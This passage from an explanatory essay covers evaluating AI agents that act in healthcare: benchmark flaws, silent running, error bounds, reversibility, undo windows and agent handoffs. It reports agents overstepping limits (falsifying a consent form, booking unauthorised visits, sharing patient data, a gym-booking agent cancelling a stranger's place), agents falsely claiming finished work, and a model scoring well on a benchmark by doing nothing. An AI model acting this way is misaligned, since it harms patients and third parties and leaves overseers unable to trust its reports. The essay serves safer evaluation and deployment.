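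In many of the tasks, the right action is to do nothing. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) found that a program that finished every task immediately, without looking at anything, passed 41.7% of an expanded 600-task version. A small model they trained to maximise its score on these tasks soon failed every task that called for action. They then built a corrected set of 508 tasks, on which doing nothing scores only 8.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on the corrected set, getting 93.3% of tasks right when no action was needed and 77.3% when action was needed.

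The original grader also fails to detect skipped safety checks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check that must precede the order, but kept the order. The grader passed all 38. It also passed nine unaltered runs in which an agent rightly ordered nothing but had never retrieved the result that would justify that decision. With a different patient, the same behaviour could have left a dangerous potassium level untreated.

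Testing each task only once also hides inconsistency. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs. One small model placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. In 26 of those 43, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. The models tested were small and compressed, and they ran with a setting that makes output more random, so the rates don't carry over to leading models. A hospital should still run each of its own test cases more than once.

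### Longer tasks

PhysicianBench comes closer to a doctor's work. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each task takes an average of 27 requests to the record system. Orders take effect in a simulated record, and scripts check that the record contains the right orders. Language models help grade the reasoning and the notes.

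GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have succeeded three times running on only about 10% of them (0.463³). So it does some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever. This is more useful to a hospital than a uniform 46% would be, provided someone can tell beforehand which tasks are which. (These results date from May, and newer models probably do better.)

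The software around the model also affects the result. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) combined the PhysicianBench tasks with 135 administrative tasks, such as prior authorisations and appeals, and 107 tasks that use medical images and other tools. They ran eight models with their ordinary software, then with software that also tracks the workflow, verifies actions and controls permissions. The success rate rose in 19 of 24 combinations of model and task set. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its software, so a hospital can't assume that the score applies to the same model in a different product.

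### Overstepping, stopping and undoing

Most benchmarks reward an agent for reaching the goal, however it gets there. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) also scores whether the agent oversteps. Its 47 simulated cases were built from the files of patient advocates, who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended. As each action happens, software checks that the agent has permission and evidence for it and that the case does not prohibit it.

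Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts and reached every required outcome in 921. In 254 of those 921 (28%), the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its attempts, but did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%. Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent.

In one case, a patient who wants a mobility scooter allows the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent fills in a consent form for that office and ticks a box stating that he has reviewed how to withdraw consent, which it never discussed with him. Later it books an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that he hasn't authorised, and gives the clinic his date of birth and insurance number. Sixteen attempts at this case reached every outcome, and all sixteen included the same false statement on the form.

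Permission failures were only slightly less common when the agent had read the guidance on consent, occurring in 29% of those attempts compared with 39% of the others. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the result is a further reason to enforce permission in fixed software.

The same benchmark shows agents stopping too soon. Of 1,053 incomplete attempts, 71% ended because the agent closed the case with required work outstanding. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32% were wrong. Evaluators should therefore check the record for the finished work rather than rely on the agent's own account.

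Other benchmarks test whether an agent hands a case over when it should. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,428 real primary care visits, some of which ended in referral to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, 70.0%, but failed to refer 67.2% of the patients who needed it. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of referrals, but it failed to manage 71.8% of the patients whom a primary care doctor could have treated. Neither balance of errors would be acceptable in an agent that acts alone, and diagnostic accuracy doesn't show which of these errors a model tends to make.

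*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) makes the agent choose whether to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) scores whether an agent defers when the record can't support a conclusion. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives its top safety score only to agents that treat an empty field as possibly incomplete, for example by asking a patient about allergies instead of telling her that she has none.

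The largest gap in the evidence is on undoing errors. Tang and Wang give credit for recovering from a failed step, but none of these benchmarks reports a separate score for reversing an order that has already taken effect. Many agents may have no such ability to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents in general, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change, and even fewer offered a way to undo effects outside the agent.

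### Studies with patients

Even a perfect benchmark score would not show how an agent affects patients. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) says that success in its simulated episodes supports claims only about those episodes. Claims about safety, workload or time saved need prospective studies, which follow real cases from the start.

One of the most relevant trials predates today's agents. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomised 32 adults who needed to adjust their long-acting insulin. Half received usual care. The other half used a voice program on a smart speaker that asked about their blood sugar and insulin use and told them what dose to take next. A clinician had set each patient's protocol, but nobody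 approved the individual dose changes.

After eight weeks, 81% of the patients with the voice program had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of those without it. Patients with the program took a median of 15 days to reach a suitable dose, while most of the comparison group hadn't reached one by the end of the trial. These are large differences in outcomes that matter to patients. But the program followed fixed rules for one drug, much like a standing order, and sixteen patients are far too few to reveal a rare harm.

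More recent studies have included more people but given the software less control over treatment. In September 2025, researchers at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta reported on an AI voice agent that phoned 2,000 mostly older patients to collect blood-pressure readings. It reached 85% of them, and 67% of those completed the call. The agent passed worrying readings and symptoms to clinical staff and did not change any treatment. The study shows that such calls are feasible, but it had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about whether they improve health.

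Halamka and Cerrato, in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare*, describe a Mayo Clinic agent that uses the electronic health record to explain prostate cancer to patients. Patients' average score for confidence about their health rose from 9.9 to 13.9 with it, but this agent only provides information. Another agent, MIRA, does act by itself and outperformed doctors at diagnosis, but this was in simulations based on past cases. Halamka and Cerrato, who work for Mayo Clinic's AI business and are broadly enthusiastic about agents, acknowledge that most studies of them haven't involved real patients. A review published in November, Ardic (2026), also found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

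Little direct evidence therefore supports letting a language-model agent change treatment without confirmation, and Utah's pilot has apparently not added any yet.

### Silent running and staged release

Silent running, also known as shadow mode, lets a hospital learn a good deal about an agent before taking any risk. The agent receives live cases and chooses an action for each, but the software records the choice and blocks the action. Staff handle the cases as usual without seeing what the agent chose.

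Suppose an agent processes 3,000 requests to move appointments without acting on them, and its choices differ from the staff's on 150. A reviewer who doesn't know which choices were the agent's can judge those 150 in a few days. She should also check a sample of the other 2,850, because the agent and the staff may have made the same mistake. The requests are real, so they include the hospital's own misspelt names and outdated phone numbers, which benchmarks tend to lack.

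Silent running works best for single decisions because the agent's actions aren't carried out. If the agent books a slot, the slot stays open, and its next step depends on a booking that doesn't exist, much as in MedAgentBench. The agent also can't ask patients anything, and nobody learns how they would have responded to its choices.

Staged release, such as Utah's three phases, can provide some of this evidence. The agent starts with low-risk cases and handles more of them, with less review, as long as the results remain good. The hospital should write down in advance the error rates at which the agent will move to the next stage or return to an earlier one, because a team that has spent a year on a project will find reasons to continue. If the hospital also chooses at random which clinics go first, it can compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting, which makes the planned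 rollout close to a randomized trial.

### The rule of three

If reviewers find no serious errors in n cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit for that rate.

If the agent makes serious errors at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one error in n cases more than 95% of the time.

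| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 100,000 actions at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A run of 250 error-free cases, the size of Utah's first phase, would be decent evidence for an agent whose worst mistake is an inconvenient appointment, but very weak evidence for one managing a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. To rule out an error rate above one in 10,000 for such a drug, a hospital would need 30,000 error-free cases.

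The upper bound on the serious error rate is usually higher than the table shows. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles, so 250 cases with no serious errors noticed give a bound of 2.4%. If only 25 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner, the bound for blood thinners is about 11%, however well the agent did with the other patients' tablets. A single serious error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

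Software errors also tend to repeat. When a model missed a permission in one of its attempts at a BABA-Bench case, it missed one again in another attempt 68% of the time. An agent that mishandles kidney failure may do so for every patient who has it, and testing the agent on 1,000 patients with healthy kidneys would not reveal the error.

Waiting for rare harms to show up in ordinary cases is a poor way to find them. A hospital can instead write test cases for the dangerous combinations of circumstances it can think of and run each one repeatedly. It can also count harmless errors, which are more common than harmful ones and often have the same causes. Neither method reliably estimates the death rate, so to prevent the worst harms, the hospital has to rely partly on limiting what the agent can do.

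### What a model update does to the evidence

The n in these calculations counts cases handled by one particular system. When the vendor replaces the model, the old cases are still some evidence about the new version, because the two are probably similar, but nobody knows how similar.

A model update can change performance in individual specialties while the average score stays about the same. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored 31.7% and 29.3% overall on PhysicianBench. But on heart cases the score rose from 27.8% to 38.9% with the newer version, and on immunology and infectious disease it fell from 38.9% to 22.2%. These groups contain few tasks, so some of the difference is chance. A hospital that used the agent only for infections would still want to know about the drop before the update went live.

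Changing the interface between a model and the records can matter as much as changing the model. In tests by Mantravadi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% through the benchmark's own interface. When they ran it through a different interface to the same kind of records, to produce training examples, only about 16% of the tasks yielded a passing run. A hospital should therefore record exactly which model, instructions, tools and harness it tested, and ask the vendor not to change any of them without notice. After a change, it can replay the stored cases, run the agent silently for a while and move it back a stage. Replaying 3,000 cases takes a computer little time, so the hospital needn't start over.

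### Comparison with current care

Requiring 30,000 clean cases may seem unreasonable, since no hospital requires them of a new doctor. Clinicians make mistakes, and patients are harmed while they wait for someone to approve a refill or answer a message. On this view, an agent should only have to do better than current care, because requiring near perfection also leads to deaths.

In an invented example, a health system handles 10,000 prescription renewals. When doctors make the decisions, 20 patients are harmed by a wrong renewal and 30 by running out of tablets during a delay. When an agent acts alone, those numbers are 30 and 5. The agent makes worse decisions than the doctors, so a review that counted only wrong renewals would reject it, even though 15 fewer patients are harmed overall.

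The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it requires more evidence than a simple error count does. It requires measuring how often current care goes wrong, and the benchmarks are little help with that. Vasudevan and colleagues, for instance, have no human baseline, so nobody knows whether a working patient advocate would do better or worse than 52.5% under the same rules. A trial would also need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that an agent cuts the rate of serious errors from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

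An agent that acts alone should also have to do better than the same agent with a well-staffed approval queue, which a comparison with today's backlog doesn't test. If most of the benefit comes from speed, the health system could have the agent prepare every renewal and pay a pharmacist to approve them at weekends. If that arrangement harmed 15 patients through bad renewals and 10 through delays, it would do better than both current care and the agent acting alone.

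## Whether an action can be undone

A pharmacist who approves prescription renewals in advance can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. If an agent renews prescriptions without that approval, someone has to undo any mistake afterwards, which isn't always possible.

Reversibility is the degree to which later actions can restore what an earlier one changed. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for AI agents, uses the strict definition from planning theory, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. In a hospital, that state includes what patients have swallowed, what people have read and who has taken an open appointment slot. Few actions stay reversible in this sense for long, so it helps to separate four cases.

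- Someone withdraws the action before it takes effect, as when a doctor cancels an order that the pharmacy hasn't filled.
- The action has taken effect, and a compensating action offsets it without erasing it. A clinic that wrongly cancelled a patient's Tuesday appointment can offer her Thursday.
- Staff correct the record, but people have already acted on the false version.
- The effect is irreversible, because nothing can prevent it any longer or make up for it.

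*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration. Someone must have saved the earlier state completely, whoever is undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. If an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, the EHR still has the old entry and a nurse may have the authority to restore it. But once a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin based on the altered allergy list, restoring the entry corrects only the record.

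It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 general software tools that agents can use, and labelled 31 of them fully restorable. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, and gave only two tools that label. Some of the disagreement between the two rounds was about whether outsiders would see the change and who could undo it.

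### Undo windows

The undo window is the time between an action and the last moment when someone can prevent its effect. An action that is reversible at first therefore becomes irreversible when the window closes.

| Action | At first | What closes the window | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book a follow-up visit | Withdraw | The time of the visit passes | Compensate: book another |
| Cancel an appointment | Withdraw | Another patient takes the slot | Compensate: offer a different slot |
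| Message a patient with instructions | Withdraw, if the message is still in a queue | The patient reads it | Compensate: send a correction |
| Send test results to the wrong person | Withdraw, if the message is still in a queue | The recipient reads them | Irreversible |
| Order a blood test | Withdraw | A nurse takes the blood | Irreversible |
| Send a prescription to a pharmacy | Withdraw | The patient collects the drug | Compensate: tell her not to take it |
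| Discontinue a drug | Withdraw | The patient misses a dose | Compensate: restart it |
| Delete an allergy | Withdraw | A doctor prescribes from the altered list | Correct the record only |
| Record a wrong diagnosis | Withdraw | Another organisation copies it | Correct the record only |
| Submit an insurance claim | Withdraw | The insurer pays | Compensate: send a corrected claim and repay |
| Close a referral for suspected cancer | Withdraw | The cancer spreads | Irreversible |
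| Give a dose of a drug | No window | The drug enters the body | Irreversible, though a few drugs have antidotes |

Reversibility is different from severity. An unnecessary blood test cannot be undone, but it harms the patient little beyond a pinprick. Anyone with access can reopen a cancer referral for weeks after it is closed, but the patient can die if no one remembers to do so.

Undoing an action also gets harder before it becomes impossible. Suppose an agent sends a wrong prescription at nine in the morning and has no control over when the pharmacist fills it or when the patient collects and takes it. An electronic cancellation is enough until the pharmacist fills it at eleven. From then until the patient collects it at five, someone has to get the pharmacy to take the bag off the shelf. After that, someone has to reach the patient before she takes the first tablet at bedtime.

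### Orders that clinicians catch within minutes

EHR logs show how often clinicians undo their own orders. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called retract-and-reorder, in which a program searches the log for a clinician who places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten minutes. The first order was probably for the wrong patient. Researchers validated the measure by phoning clinicians soon afterwards. Interruptions accounted for about 81% of the wrong-patient orders.

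In 2018, clinicians at one large health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour. Of the cancelled orders, 11,537 fitted the wrong-patient pattern, about 32 a day. In another 112,114 cases, the clinician reordered for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose.

These clinicians all caught the order in time, so the numbers show that undoing works when the person who made the mistake notices it almost at once. The program can find only orders that somebody cancelled, so it can't measure how often nobody notices.

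The measure could miss an agent's mistakes entirely. The program excludes computer-generated orders and counts only cases in which the same clinician cancels and reorders. An agent that has confused two patients has no reason to cancel the order until it receives new information. If agents took over ordering, the wrong-patient count could fall to zero even if patients were no safer. Spector and colleagues suggest extending the method to orders that one clinician places and another cancels, which would work much better for agents.

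### Cancelled prescriptions that patients still receive

When a doctor discontinues a drug in the EHR, the pharmacy's separate software may still list the prescription as active, with refills. A pharmacist interviewed for *CancelRx case study* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2023) described a patient whose doctor had replaced one beta blocker, atenolol, with another, metoprolol. The patient didn't know about the switch and kept requesting atenolol, so she received both drugs and may have taken them at the same time.

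CancelRx is an electronic message that tells a pharmacy to stop dispensing a prescription. It travels over the same network as the original prescription and carries an identifier that lets the pharmacy's software find the right entry, deactivate it and notify the prescriber. In *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*, Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023) followed 53,298 discontinued prescriptions at one health system. The share that pharmacies dispensed after the prescriber had stopped the drug fell from 8.0% before CancelRx to 1.4% afterwards. The fall was immediate and lasted, so CancelRx is the likely cause even though the study had no comparison group. By earlier estimates, about a third of such dispensing carries a high risk of harm.

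About 14% of discontinuations in the study by Pitts and colleagues still produced no cancellation message. Messages that are sent can also fail. Watterson, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *CancelRx implementation*, observed pharmacists at work and found that the automatic match could fail if the patient had moved the prescription to another pharmacy or if it was more than five years old. The pharmacist can then reply "No Match Found", and someone at the clinic has to follow up on the prescription.

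*Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites success rates of 92.4% and 93% from two earlier studies. NCPDP (2025), which maintains the message standard, also reports 93%, up from 34% before CancelRx. It says the average time to cancel fell from 27 hours to the same day. In 27 hours, a patient can collect a drug and take several doses. Surescripts, which runs the network, counted 277.8 million cancellation requests in 2025. At a 7% failure rate, more than 19 million of these would have failed, though many would have been for treatment that had already ended.

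One pharmacist told the interviewers that she no longer really read those routine messages, because so many were about old antibiotics. A doctor who is only tidying the medication list may also cancel a drug by mistake when the patient still needs it, and pharmacists in the interviews couldn't reactivate a prescription once CancelRx had matched and stopped it. An agent that discontinues a drug should therefore treat the job as unfinished until the pharmacy confirms it, and shouldn't assume it can reverse the cancellation.

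### Copies of a corrected error

When a clinician marks an EHR entry as made in error, the software normally removes it from the ordinary view but keeps the old version in the history, so that investigators can see what people relied on. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* calls an order "voided" when a clinician discontinues it in a way that marks it as a mistake. In *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, clinicians voided 0.5% of 5.8 million orders, and 4% of those that students had entered.

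Marking a chart entry as wrong changes only that record. By then the entry may also be in the pharmacy's list, a discharge letter, the insurer's file and notes that other clinicians have pasted from the chart, and each copy has to be corrected separately. One study that Watterson and colleagues cite found that discontinued drugs accounted for 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy medication lists. Corrections can also get lost within a single system. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress that updates to a patient's medication list in the department's new EHR didn't routinely show up at the next appointment (VA OIG, 2024).

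An agent that read the medication list before it was corrected may still have the old list in the text it is working from, so it should read the list again before it acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command, since cancelling a request doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. For example, "Removed from this chart; pharmacy not yet notified" is more useful to a nurse than "Undo successful".

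### Holding queues and dry runs

Software can lengthen the undo window by delaying the action. When the agent asks to send a patient a message, the harness puts it in a queue. If nobody objects within, say, 30 minutes and the automatic checks pass, the harness sends the message. Otherwise, it deletes the message unsent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole tasks. It makes reversible changes in a private copy and keeps outward-facing actions in an "effect outbox" until it has validated the task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back what it can, lets reversible outside actions go ahead, and blocks irreversible ones until the task is ready to commit.

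A queue suits messages much better than bookings. While an appointment request waits in the queue for 30 minutes, another patient may take the slot. An insurer also can't approve or deny a treatment until the request leaves the queue.

A queue is also useless if nobody checks it. The VA's new EHR, made by Oracle Cerner, sent orders with incomplete routing details to an "unknown queue" without alerting the clinicians who had placed them. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that about 11,000 orders, most of them for radiology, went there between October 2020 and June 2021. According to the VA's Office of Inspector General, reviewers identified 149 adverse events, including 2 major and 52 moderate ones. This queue wasn't designed as a safeguard, but a safety queue that nobody is responsible for checking would fail in the same way.

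In a dry run, the agent works out its whole plan and shows the predicted changes before it makes any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a chance for the user to approve or modify the plan. Dry runs expose gross mistakes well, such as a plan to cancel 400 appointments when the clinic expected four. But if a person has to approve each plan, the agent is no longer acting without prior confirmation. The prediction may also be out of date by the time the agent acts, and no simulation can establish whether a patient will read a message or misunderstand it.

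### Version history

Version history saves the state of a record before each change so that staff can restore it. However, restoring an earlier version can also remove correct changes made since then. Suppose an agent wrongly edits a patient's chart at nine, a nurse adds a new latex allergy at ten, and someone restores the version from before nine at eleven. This removes the allergy from the chart along with the agent's error.

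Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files. In every test with a later edit, restoring the whole file erased that edit. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change, which worked when the later edit was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged. In a similar database test, software reversed the agent's change to an entry only if nobody had altered the entry since.

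Undoing a change to a medical record requires the careful method, with a clinician to settle the conflicts. Even then, version history restores only what is in the record, and can't retrieve a letter already sent or a tablet already given.

### Sagas

A task that crosses several organisations has no single record to restore. Sagas, which the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, handle this by pairing each step with a compensating step. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

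| Step | Compensating step |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Book the procedure | Release the slot |
| 2. Book transport | Cancel the transport |
| 3. Tell the patient to stop her blood thinner, as the clinic's protocol requires | Tell her to restart it |
| 4. Get the insurer's approval | Withdraw the request |

If the insurer refuses at step 4, the software tells the patient to restart the drug, then cancels the transport, then releases the slot. Even if all three commands succeed, the patient can still be at risk, because she may not read the message about the drug and nothing can restore the protection she lost.

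The clinic should get the insurer's approval first and send the instruction about the blood thinner last. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, also recommend postponing irreversible steps. They argue that the unavoidable losses from undoing work depend on the available tools rather than the model's skill, since even an excellent model can't unsend a delivered email. When the user's instructions changed in their simulated tasks, going back only to the first conflicting step gave results about as good as starting over and discarded far less finished work. So if a patient no longer needs transport, the clinic shouldn't have to give up the procedure slot.

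Sagas have other weaknesses when a language model runs them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises the existing system SagaLLM for relying on the model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model can invent them. An invented booking number might cancel another patient's slot. Staff can avoid this by pairing each action with its compensating operation in advance and having ordinary software save the booking numbers. According to *Always-On Agents*, an agent that crashes and replays its steps can also duplicate irreversible actions, such as sending the same payment twice.

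The most serious limitation is that a saga starts to compensate only when a step reports a failure. If the agent books the right procedure for the wrong patient, every step reports success, so the saga does not compensate.

### The gym waiting list

Even a well-designed undo fails if the agent isn't allowed to perform it. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man called Andrew, whose AI agent had been booking gym classes for him. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent, built with the OpenClaw framework and running on Claude, replied that while testing the system it had already cancelled the place of the person at the front, which moved Andrew up to third.

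Andrew told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, because the gym's booking software did not let one user make a booking or join a waiting list for another. The software had allowed the cancellation because it never checked who owned the booking. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the waiting list, and apparently nobody told them. The ABC reported that the agent made the cancellation before Andrew asked to jump the queue, although some commentators argued that his request had invited the behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by recommending that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

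An agent can therefore have permission to cancel a place without having permission to restore it. The agent should never have been able to cancel the stranger's place. Giving it permission to restore the place would have been the wrong remedy, because the software rightly stopped the agent from acting in a stranger's name.

Clinics also let some people cancel things they can't restore, often for good reasons. For example, a scheduler may be able to cancel a scan that only a doctor can reorder. Before a hospital lets an agent cancel anything, staff can make a test booking, cancel it with the agent's login, and try to restore it with the same login. They should also check that the test patient gets the same place back, because the software would count even a new booking at the end of a six-week queue as a success.

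### The expected harm of an error

The value of an undo depends on whether anyone uses it in time. Let d be the chance that someone detects an error within the undo window, c the cost of undoing it, and H the full harm if nobody does. Then

expected harm per error = d × c + (1 − d) × H

Suppose an agent wrongly cancels an appointment. On an invented scale of harm, reinstating it counts as 1 unit, for staff time and inconvenience. Losing a routine check-up counts as 10 units, and losing a scan for suspected cancer counts as 1,000.

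| Wrongly cancelled appointment | d = 0.2 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine check-up (c = 1, H = 10) | 8.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Scan for suspected cancer (c = 1, H = 1,000) | 800.2 | 100.9 | 11.0 |

The two cancellations are equally easy to reverse, but at 90% detection the average loss per error is more than 50 times as high for the scan. Making the scan's cancellation easier to reverse would hardly help, since even reducing c to zero would lower that loss by less than one unit. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would lower it by about 90 units. In general, each extra percentage point of detection lowers the average loss by (H − c)/100.

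Real values of d are hard to find, and the closest available figures differ widely. In *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists*, pharmacists or patients in South Korea caught 88.3% of 9,046 reported errors before anyone took the drug. In *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward*, a study at an Ethiopian hospital, 97.75% of 491 errors reached the patient. Some of the difference is probably due to method, because pharmacists can more easily report the errors they catch than the ones they miss.

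The Korean reports also suggest that d falls towards the end of the medication path. Prescribing errors made up 89.5% of all reports but only 10% of the harmful errors, while dispensing errors made up 6.7% of reports and 73.3% of the harmful errors. Pharmacists check doctors' prescriptions, but once a drug has been dispensed, often only the patient can check it.

d will often be lower for an agent than for a clinician taking the same action, because the clinician is looking at the screen when the order goes to the wrong patient. A hospital can estimate d by planting mistakes in the records of test patients and timing how long staff take to notice. If they take three days on average and a cancelled appointment slot goes to someone else within an hour, the cancellation can't be reversed in practice.

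### "Automate what is reversible"

A popular rule would let agents act alone when someone can reverse the result. AI Health Pulse, a consultant's newsletter, calls booking a follow-up visit reversible and low-harm, but says a person should stay involved in submitting claims or changing the clinical record because those actions are final. Arora and colleagues list reversible actions as one way to limit an agent's risk, and would not use an agent at all where its actions are irreversible or high-stakes.

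The rule is a reasonable first filter, but it misclassifies some actions. Insurers accept corrected claims, so a wrong claim is often easier to fix than a lost appointment. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command isn't enough to justify autonomy.

Errors that nobody notices are the clearest problem. When d is zero, the expected harm is H, so a reversible action is as dangerous as an irreversible one. Many of these errors are omissions. If an agent wrongly closes a referral, the specialist never learns that the patient exists, the family doctor assumes the hospital has the case, and the patient waits for a letter. The VA rated the risk from its unknown queue as "very difficult to detect", and VA OIG found that the software's maker had never told users the queue existed.

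When an agent makes many errors at once, staff may not have time to undo them all, even if they notice immediately. Suppose an agent discontinues a drug for 2,000 patients whose next dose is due in 12 hours. A pharmacist needs ten minutes to check each patient and arrange a new prescription. Ten pharmacists working without a break can restore 720 prescriptions in time, and the other 1,280 patients miss at least one dose. A program could restore all 2,000 entries in seconds, but it might also restart drugs that doctors had since stopped on purpose, and some pharmacies couldn't reactivate prescriptions they had already cancelled. So d has to mean the chance that staff detect an error early enough to finish undoing it, and it falls as the number of simultaneous errors rises.

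Delay can also do harm while an action can still be undone. Audacy's *Problems continue to plague VA electronic health record rollout, IG says* describes a homeless patient at risk of suicide whose order for psychiatric follow-up went to the unknown queue. Staff could presumably have rerouted the order at any time. Nobody scheduled the appointment, and the patient later contacted a crisis line and reported holding a razor.

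Holding an action back for safety can also do harm by delaying it. Suppose 1% of an agent's messages are wrong, and an uncaught error does 100 units more harm than a caught one. If holding every message for two hours raises the chance of catching an error from 30% to 80%, it prevents an average of 0.5 units of harm per message (0.01 × 0.5 × 100). The hold is worthwhile for appointment reminders, which are almost as useful two hours later. It would be a bad idea for a warning to a doctor that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, even though that message can't be unsent either.

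## Handoffs from one agent to another

A wrongly closed referral can go unnoticed because everyone thinks somebody else is handling it. Agents that work in teams constantly pass tasks to one another, so the same thing can happen between them.

A handoff is the transfer of a task, its context and responsibility for it from one agent or person to another. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a clinical handoff as a transfer of patient information and accountability between two health professionals. An agent can't be accountable in the way a nurse is, so its handoffs have to include details that colleagues often leave unsaid.

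Suppose the discharge system of Arora and colleagues is handling a patient who is going home after a chest infection. The ward has stopped her ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, because her kidneys were working less well. The coordinating agent hands her follow-up to the insurer-and-scheduling agent. If the hospital lets that agent book visits, a complete handoff might contain the following.

| What passes | In this case |
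| --- | --- |
| The task | Book a clinic visit and a kidney blood test within seven days of discharge |
| The context | The ward stopped ramipril on Monday because kidney function had fallen |
| The limits of authority | May book at the hospital's own clinics; may not advise on any drug |
| The open uncertainties | Nobody has asked whether she still has ramipril at home |
| The responsibility | The receiving agent has the task once it accepts; if it finds no slot by 3 p.m., the task goes to the discharge nurse |

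In a tool call, by contrast, an agent asks software for one operation and gets the result back. When the medication agent looks up the pharmacy's list, it is still responsible for reconciling the drugs. A message only gives information, so if the medication agent reports that the pharmacy still lists ramipril, nobody has yet taken on the job of getting it cancelled. Developers may build handoffs, tool calls and messages from the same kind of software request, so the code alone doesn't show which one has taken place. A more useful test is who has to act next if no further message arrives.

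Most businesses still use simpler handoffs than the discharge system does. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and had not yet seen any of them deliberately connect agents across several business functions. In customer-facing systems, one agent typically passes the request and its whole original context to a specialist agent, and often only one agent is active at a time.

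### Handoffs between clinicians

Hospitals have studied handoffs between doctors for much longer, because a patient's doctors change with every shift. I-PASS is a checklist named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last part, also called read-back, the incoming doctor restates what she heard.

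Starmer and her colleagues (2014) tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then measured again at the same time of year as before. Residents (doctors in training) attended a two-hour workshop, practised in simulations and got feedback from senior doctors who watched them. A nurse at each hospital searched records and reports for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

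*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, in a study of 10,740 admissions. Preventable injuries fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Injuries that involved no error hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from later patients being easier to treat. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program began.

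The study had no comparison group, and the improvement was uneven. Error rates fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. Two hospitals that began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, so part of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually bad period. Medication errors, almost half of the total at the start, fell only from 12.0 to 11.1 per 100 admissions, which could be due to chance. This result is discouraging for a discharge system whose main clinical purpose is to reconcile medications.

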